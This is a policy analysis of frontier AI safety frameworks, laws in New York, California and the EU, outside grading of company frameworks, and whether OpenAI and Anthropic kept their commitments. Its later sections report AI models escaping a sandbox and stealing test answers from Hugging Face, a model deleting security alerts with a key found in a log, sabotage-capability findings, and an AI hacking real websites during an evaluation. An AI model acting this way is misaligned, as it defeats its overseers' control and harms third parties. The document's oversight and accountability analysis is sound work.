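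The RAISE Act originally contained an outside standard. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law has no such ban. Its maximum penalties are also much lower than the original $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

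Hochul had a point, since "unreasonable" is about as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". But a court would have decided what "unreasonable" meant, whereas OpenAI decides for itself what is sufficient.

### The European Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way.

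The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains a fuller stopping condition than most companies have written for themselves. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before proceeding. It must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. The clause makes no exception for signatories whose competitors are less careful.

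Its weak point is the word "acceptable", because each signatory writes its own criteria. The Code does limit that freedom:

- The criteria must include measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached.
- The signatory must add a safety margin, in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities or its safeguards fail.
- It must estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far.
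- It must justify all this to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption. It also gets a report on each model before release, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can therefore examine a company's reasoning in a way that the public can't. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks, and only "as necessary". Mistral could therefore sign the Code while the institute was still urging it to publish a full framework.

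The Code also leaves signatories less discretion on some points than their own policies do. For example, a signatory's security goal must address "insider threats", whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders. But a signatory still decides how capable an insider it plans for. The security rules don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download, which is a form of marginal-risk reasoning.

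Of the three sets of rules, only the Code sets a minimum standard for frameworks. Every update must keep a framework at least "state-of-the-art", and each signatory must check once a year whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is still adequate. Because the state of the art can change, this standard might fall if the leading companies all adopted weaker practices, unless the AI Office measured it against what was technically possible.

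### Why a vaguer text is safer

Requiring companies to follow whatever they publish gives them an incentive to publish little. A company that promises 1,000 hours of expert attacks on its filters and stops after 900 has violated its framework, but if it had promised only "appropriate testing", it could have stopped after 100 and argued that it had complied.

A company can limit this legal exposure by keeping its ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI focuses its *Frontier Governance Framework* on "specific regulatory obligations" and leaves practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise says that it meets its legal duties through documents separate from the RSP. OpenAI's two documents can be compared directly to see whether the legal one promises less.

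| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Models that evade human control | Research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| A model at the highest tier | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels; no stated halt to training |
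| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on three conditions | No such exception |
| Outside testers | OpenAI "will work with" them where it deems deeper testing warranted and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Changes | Leadership approves | A board committee reviews material changes; OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days |

OpenAI's legal document is stricter than its policy in four of the six rows, but those rows mostly follow what the laws already require. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from SB 53, which also covers models that evade control and sets the 30-day limit. Where the laws leave the content to the company, as they do for outside testing and as California's does for halting, OpenAI promised less in the legal text, which is roughly what we would expect from the incentive.

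OpenAI may also have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. If it could be fined for breaking any promise in its Preparedness Framework, it might delete the boldest ones, so keeping the framework voluntary could preserve them. The framework also covers models below the law's computing-power thresholds, which matters if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

Separating the documents doesn't remove all legal risk from the voluntary one. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An attorney general could also argue that the Preparedness Framework is a "frontier AI framework", since SB 53 defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI has designated the other document as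 its frontier AI framework, and a court might have to decide whether that designation excludes the Preparedness Framework.

European law adds requirements that OpenAI's public summary of its framework doesn't state. As a signatory to the Code, OpenAI accepts the rule against continuing development when the risk is unacceptable, though the summary doesn't repeat that rule for training. The Code also requires measurable tiers for each risk it names, including harmful manipulation, for which the summary has none. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more, but the published text appears to fall short in a way the regulator could question.

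### Enforcement so far

European regulators have been asking questions and issuing warnings. They can now also inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported in August. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. But the staff is small for the job, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

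The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to put their operations in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have used those stronger powers yet.

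California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled people about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times. OpenAI admitted these incidents to investigators but had told the public about only 27. Those numbers alone don't prove deception, because OpenAI may have neither promised nor been legally required to disclose every incident.

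In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The claims in Xinhua's account rest on older, general laws rather than SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could count as an "unlawful" practice, but Xinhua does not report that the complaint argues this. The remedies may help explain the choice. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty when a company breaks its framework, but not for a court order to change its conduct. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, repay money it improperly obtained and give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500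 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted them.

The suit doesn't yet show that a state can enforce a framework's wording. *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), treats much of SB 53's effect as undecided. California has to choose which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. The report concludes that the state also needs better capacity to evaluate models, fuller information on serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the report's contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in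 it.

### What Washington has added

In October 2026 the White House and some leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a voluntary document that sets out a path towards self-regulation, and considers it a positive step in many ways that leaves other questions unanswered. The commitment may encourage companies to adopt similar practices, but it creates none of the three legal duties.

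Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they would make compulsory:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
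- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state rules. Of the three, Schiff's bill would most restrict a company with a model of doubtful safety, because the company could no longer release the model just because it judged its own safeguards sufficient.

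### How much detail to put into law

If a regulator set a detailed standard, such as how long a filter had to withstand expert attackers, a company would gain nothing by leaving the number out of its framework. Competitors would face the same costs, which is Amodei's main reason for favoring common rules. Inspectors could also compare companies' results.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for safety and robustness standards set by governments. Microsoft also wants legislators to establish powers in advance, so that officials could first ask for more information or safeguards and then, if necessary, restrict access to computing power. It wants governments to build on practices already emerging in the industry, which would save time but also give the companies a large say in the standards they have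 to meet.

The main argument against fixing details in law early is that nobody yet knows which ones are right. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. Anthropic's history supports the worry, because it abandoned its fixed testing budget, sixfold buffer and three-month schedule 13 months after adopting them. If California had written those numbers into SB 53, Anthropic would have had to keep following them until legislators changed the law. SB 53 does contain one number that could become outdated, the threshold of 10^26 operations. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review such definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

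This objection applies mainly to rules about particular tests and safeguards. Rules requiring companies to publish measurable pass marks before testing a model, or to give 60 days' notice before weakening a precaution, would not depend on which tests were best that year. California, New York and the EU all let a company disclose a weaker framework after adopting it. New York's new office can consider additional publication requirements, but it is unclear whether that power covers advance notice.

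## How outside reviewers grade the frameworks

California and New York leave the content of a framework almost entirely to the company, so outsiders with no legal powers have begun judging its quality. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven criteria and grades from A to F. It covered both how well a framework would work and how likely the company was to follow it. That October SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rated companies on everything they had made public. Its next ratings, reported in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025), used 65 criteria and covered only the frameworks.

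Stelling and colleagues (2025) developed those ratings into the most detailed grading of the texts so far, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and revised it in March 2026. Their results are much less favorable than METR's count of common elements. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve published frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave the same twelve companies a median score of 20% for governance.

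### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The criteria come from risk management in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four groups of equal weight: finding the risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 100% means nothing could reasonably be better. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

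One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency between companies. The team published more than 100,000 words of reasons for its scores, so a company that disagrees with a mark can see which sentence lost it points.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%.

| Group of criteria | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
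|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The last column gives the score for a hypothetical company that copied the best-scoring text on every criterion from its rivals. It would score 51%, nearly three times the median. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from outside the five companies that the study treats as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The leaders may have something to learn from those texts, but companies with less capable models may also be able to promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises soon.

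The 28% in that column looks like a mistake. It equals OpenAI's score, which would be possible only if no other company beat OpenAI on any criterion in the group, but G42 scored 90% for its security thresholds and OpenAI scored 10%. Recalculating from the component scores in the study's appendix gives about 39%, which would raise the overall figure by roughly three points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies score badly on risk analysis partly because good methods don't exist yet. At 39%, risk analysis would still have the lowest ceiling of the four groups, but companies could improve more by copying each other than the published figure implies.

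### What scored lowest

The median company scored about 7% for stating how much risk it would accept, and only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored 10% or more. A full statement of risk tolerance combines a harm with a probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. No company has published one. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't say what probability of it would be acceptable, so it scored 10% on the criterion covering probabilities.

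This gap is one reason why outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

Typical scores were even lower in several other areas:

- No company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.
- The median was 6% for measures against models that escape human control.
- Eight companies scored zero, and the other four 10%, for looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet. OpenAI's first framework had promised a "dedicated workstream" for new categories of risk.
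- All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

That last result matters because an outside test is weaker evidence that a company has kept its commitments if the company can edit the report. Audits could help, and two companies scored well for promising them. G42 got 90% for annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic got 75% for its roughly annual review, which covers only procedure.

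### From a clause to a score

One of the 65 criteria covers stopping conditions. For full marks, a company must commit to pausing development or release for as long as its safeguards fall short. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at the Critical level, which meets much of the main requirement. But it doesn't explain how it would withdraw a released model, so Stelling and colleagues gave it 50%.

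Three other companies also got 50%, the highest score. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause training and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but used softer language about release. Meta promised to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

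xAI's clause does not seem to deserve the same score as OpenAI's. OpenAI has said what it will do, while xAI has said only what it may do, in wording the study calls heavily hedged. Presumably xAI gained marks for mentioning a shutdown at all. The scale may also have contributed, since it has no step between 25% and 50%. The four clauses are a better guide than their identical scores to which company has committed to stop.

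The criterion also has little effect on the total score. It makes up 20% of a subgroup that makes up 65% of one of the four groups, so a perfect stopping condition adds 3.25 points out of 100. Anthropic scored 50% on it, which added about 1.6 points. If Anthropic had scored zero on this criterion after dropping its pause, and nothing else had changed, its total would have fallen from 34% to about 33%.

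### A panel that grades companies

The Future of Life Institute uses a different method for its index, whose latest edition appeared in July 2026. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, organized under 37 indicators in six domains. One domain covers safety frameworks, and others cover companies' risk assessments, the harms their products already cause, and how openly they share information. Each expert gave each company a letter grade in each domain, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell which parts of a framework raised or lowered a company's grade.

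Anthropic got a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The panel made many of the same complaints as Stelling and colleagues. It wanted measurable thresholds from all four companies, and it wanted some of them to add independent audits or clearer authority to stop a release.

The lower grades are harder to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, though neither has published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI, which has published a framework, got a D, only one step higher.

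Companies also earn credit for cooperating with the institute, since one of the index's 37 indicators is whether they answered its survey. That indicator belongs to the domain on information sharing and doesn't affect the grade for frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

### Where the graders disagree

Both sets of reviewers put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. They disagree about the companies below.

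| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the study, but the institute's panel rated Google DeepMind higher. The gap is much wider on AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, where Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the different results to what each grader counts. Their study considers only the framework, where Meta spells out how a catastrophe might unfold and Google DeepMind often writes "may". The other graders also consider safety research, model documentation and other evidence of what a company does.

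A grader who rewards detail can also favour a company that writes at length about its strengths. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, with nearly three pages that name its encryption standards. The detail probably reflects real expertise, since Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. But its framework has no clause to stop it from training a dangerous model.

Reviewers judged OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group differently. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having an expert committee that advises management on risk. The institute's panel noted that management can ignore the committee, and told OpenAI to remove that power. Both read the framework correctly, but the panel's point matters more in a dispute over a release.

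The graders also reacted differently to Anthropic's February rewrite. Stelling and colleagues cited it as an example of a company explaining a change publicly, unlike some of its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the industry's retreat from pausing a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its part in it. Even so, Anthropic's overall grade was unchanged from the previous edition, at C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

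### Whether older industries are a fair yardstick

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young, whereas nuclear power and aviation have had decades to work out how to manage risk. Whether it is fair to grade companies against aspirational criteria depends on the criterion.

It seems fair for governance. A company can appoint a risk officer, set up a risk committee or have internal auditors check its work without a scientific breakthrough, and banks have done all three for years. Yet the median score was zero both for having an executive risk officer and for having a risk committee of senior managers.

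Probabilities are harder to estimate. An aircraft engineer can estimate how often a part fails from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable records of pandemics caused with AI. Any figure a company gave for the risk left after its safeguards would be mostly judgment. This is a good reason to be lenient with companies that can't prove their safeguards keep the risk below a limit, but a weaker excuse for not setting one, because a limit describes how much risk the company is willing to accept and needs no data. OpenAI could publish a limit now, even if it couldn't yet show that it was meeting it.

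The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared the companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. It credited the standards with systematic rigour but found that they were often abstract, had not been designed for frontier AI and changed too slowly to keep up with it. It recommended combining that rigour with the ideas the companies had developed for frontier models. A grader who relied only on the older standards might give little credit for a well-designed capability threshold, which is one of the more useful parts of the companies' frameworks.

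Developers also object to precise thresholds because of competition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a reason for common rules or an explicit exception like OpenAI's, but it doesn't explain why a company should leave its own standard undefined when no rival is involved.

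### What a high score can't tell

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could still score well if it set a threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it, or if it promised an audit and then hired an auditor who knew little about AI. A company with strong private practices but a framework that describes few of them would score too low. The study does not settle whether companies with better scores behave better. With only twelve companies and very few cases of a demanding clause taking effect, any correlation would be weak evidence.

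The Future of Life Institute is more pessimistic. It compared public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial behaviour and lobbying, and concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

Companies could also write their frameworks to score well on the rubric. OpenAI scored zero for a risk committee of senior managers, an executive risk officer and internal audit. By the study's weights, full marks for all three would add almost five points and put OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic. Raising the score for its halt clause from 50% to 100% would add only 1.6 points. The three changes might do some good, but OpenAI could make them without becoming any more likely to stop training a dangerous model.

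G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's involvement. A company that takes advice from risk specialists should end up with a better document by the specialists' criteria, so the score needn't mean that the graders favoured G42. But it does show that knowing what the graders want helps. The prospect of fines, by contrast, pushes companies towards vaguer promises.

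### Grades for texts that have changed

Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, both of which have since been replaced. OpenAI's 33% still applies to its current text. Anthropic's current policy could score higher or lower than the 34% its old one received. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped some promises that had earned high marks, including those to notify the US government about models that needed stronger protection and to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release, but it also added things that earn marks under the criteria, such as outside review in some cases.

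Small changes to a framework can change its score when reviewers reapply the criteria. During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks and lost marks. xAI changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some emergencies to "may notify". Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 to illustrate one threshold for AI research, but replaced it with a comparison to "historical rates". Neither company published a clear reason for its changes.

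The Future of Life Institute has graded the 2026 rewrites only as part of its broader panel review, using evidence up to June 3. Its grades therefore cover Anthropic's removal of the pause and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, but not version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July, or OpenAI's decision in August to slow its work on Astra.

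## Whether companies kept their commitments

A high grade for a framework means little if the company doesn't follow it. Promises to publish something are the easiest to judge, because it's enough to check whether the document was published by the promised date. Promises about safeguards inside a company are much harder to judge, and a company and its critics often disagree about what it promised.

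### Documents due in 2025

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the French summit of February 2025. In March, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, so at most twelve of the eventual twenty signatories met the deadline. METR's list had not grown by December. The other eight signatories had broken their promise, though IBM and Samsung had made partial attempts.

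Some of the twelve companies only partly kept their commitment. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. The frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia lack the thresholds that signatories had agreed to set.

Three disputes that year concerned safety reports on individual models. Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 to report publicly on the abilities, limitations and risks of significant new models. xAI had not signed that pledge, but in Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments.

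| Model | What the company did | Its reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Opened it to users in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later | The first release was "experimental" | Kept late |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Released it in April 2025 without a safety report | It was not a frontier model | Disputed |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Released it in July 2025 and published a safety report about six weeks later | It had tested the model for dangerous capabilities | Kept late, though xAI had promised no date |

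Google's answer was weak, because the public could already use the model and its risks did not depend on the label. OpenAI had a better case, because the pledge may not have covered GPT-4.1. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, quote the pledge as covering models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 as one example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 was probably covered if "current" meant July 2023, but probably not if the frontier moves as companies release better models, because OpenAI was already selling stronger ones.

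OpenAI has reported promptly on its main 2026 models. It published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on February 5, the same week it released the model, and a long card for Astra. The EU Code now requires Google and xAI to send the AI Office a report before they release a model the Code covers, but the public may never see those reports.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before a model with that rating is deployed internally at large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

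The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking its framework or the law. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report released with the model. The model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed that it lacked this ability.

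Critics read the same framework as clearly requiring the safeguards whenever a model is rated High. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

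The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI writes in the introduction that the High rating is "activating the associated safeguards" and mentions no exception. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one early run, the model set off security alerts, then deleted the alerts using a key it found in a log. But it solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

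OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out High ability. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it left those safeguards off because it had no positive result. Apollo Research tested the model for OpenAI and found it better at sabotage than earlier models. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of this kind. Apollo's sabotage tests used short tasks and told the model to misbehave, so they are not direct evidence of long-range autonomy.

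Whether OpenAI kept its commitment is disputed, but the critics have the better reading. The framework's table ties the safeguards to the cyber rating, and OpenAI's clarification is weak evidence of what the rule meant before, because OpenAI issued it alongside the model it exempted. OpenAI may have intended the narrower rule all along. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time, and no authority appears to have ruled on the question since.

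### The Hugging Face break-in

The argument resumed in July 2026 over a more serious case. Two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and stole the answers to their test from Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, identified them as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. That would make it hard for OpenAI to reuse its February defence, a lack of long-range autonomy.

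OpenAI later acknowledged that it was not yet monitoring every run in which models could use tools, and Constantin reported that this monitoring did not cover the model that escaped. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The framework did not clearly require OpenAI to monitor every such test. It required safeguards against misalignment that were good enough for a High model, but left the choice of measures largely to OpenAI, which could have relied on a sealed test environment instead of monitoring. The appendix made round-the-clock monitoring compulsory for High models, but listed it among security practices, and it is doubtful that this requirement covered a model's own behaviour during a test. The duty to guard against misalignment also began only with "large-scale internal deployment", and a hacking test may not count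 as deployment.

OpenAI probably did not break a specific promise to monitor, but whether it broke the wider promise is disputed. If its staff were already using Sol heavily, which seems likely for a model it had just released, OpenAI was required to have the misalignment safeguards in place for that model regardless of what happened in the test. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where those safeguards were. The incident suggests that OpenAI's rule applied too late, since the models did the damage during testing, before anyone had to decide whether a deployment was large.

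Experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical, in which case OpenAI owed a halt to development. Johnston thought a plain reading supported them, but pointed out that the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question about Critical. It said that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report, and it has since done so. That makes the promise of a report kept, while the duty to halt over these models remains impossible to check without OpenAI's own assessment of them. (OpenAI's later decision to rate Astra as Critical concerned a different model.)

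### Anthropic's missing filters

The clearest known breach of a safeguard commitment is Anthropic's, and it is public because the company disclosed it. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it promised filters that would stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic discovered this almost a year after making the promise.

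Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so Anthropic could review the conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors' checks were too weak to stop even people seeking known weapons. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

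Anthropic had a Claude model search every message that people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It also wrote that the discovery suggested similar problems were more likely to exist.

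Anthropic seems to have broken its commitment. Its policy at the time allowed lighter protection for its own staff and sufficiently trusted users if access controls and monitoring replaced the strictest filters. That exception does not cover 50,000 people whom Anthropic had not vetted and whose conversations it was not logging. The apparent lack of harm makes the breach less serious, but the search for harm relied on one AI model, which could have missed something.

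In a related lapse involving a more capable model, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an access key and tried models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Mowshowitz gives another example in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the company's August report. During one evaluation, Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back.

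Anthropic had admitted to smaller breaches in October 2024, after its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic listed four:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the autonomy test named in the policy without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous rule required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
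- Tests in one area could not establish the required sixfold safety buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these had created more than minimal risk, which is plausible. It then doubled the testing interval and dropped the fixed buffer. It may have been right to change rules that worked badly, but its compliance improved partly because the rules became easier to follow.

### Risk Reports on schedule

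Anthropic has kept its commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The commitment took effect on February 24, 2026, and the first report came out that month. The second came out on August 14, less than six months after the commitment took effect, and is 186 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The third is due by mid-February 2027.

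The August report covered events only up to July 15, which left exactly the 30-day gap that Anthropic had written into the policy a few weeks earlier. But Anthropic was candid in the report. Besides the missing filters, it disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 and corrected its earlier work. It had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in the February report, and The Next Web reports that it now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

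Version 3.0 of the RSP required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks whenever it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. It published one for Mythos Preview on April 7, the day it announced the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a LessWrong post, argues that this was too late because launch partners appeared to have already had access for some weeks.

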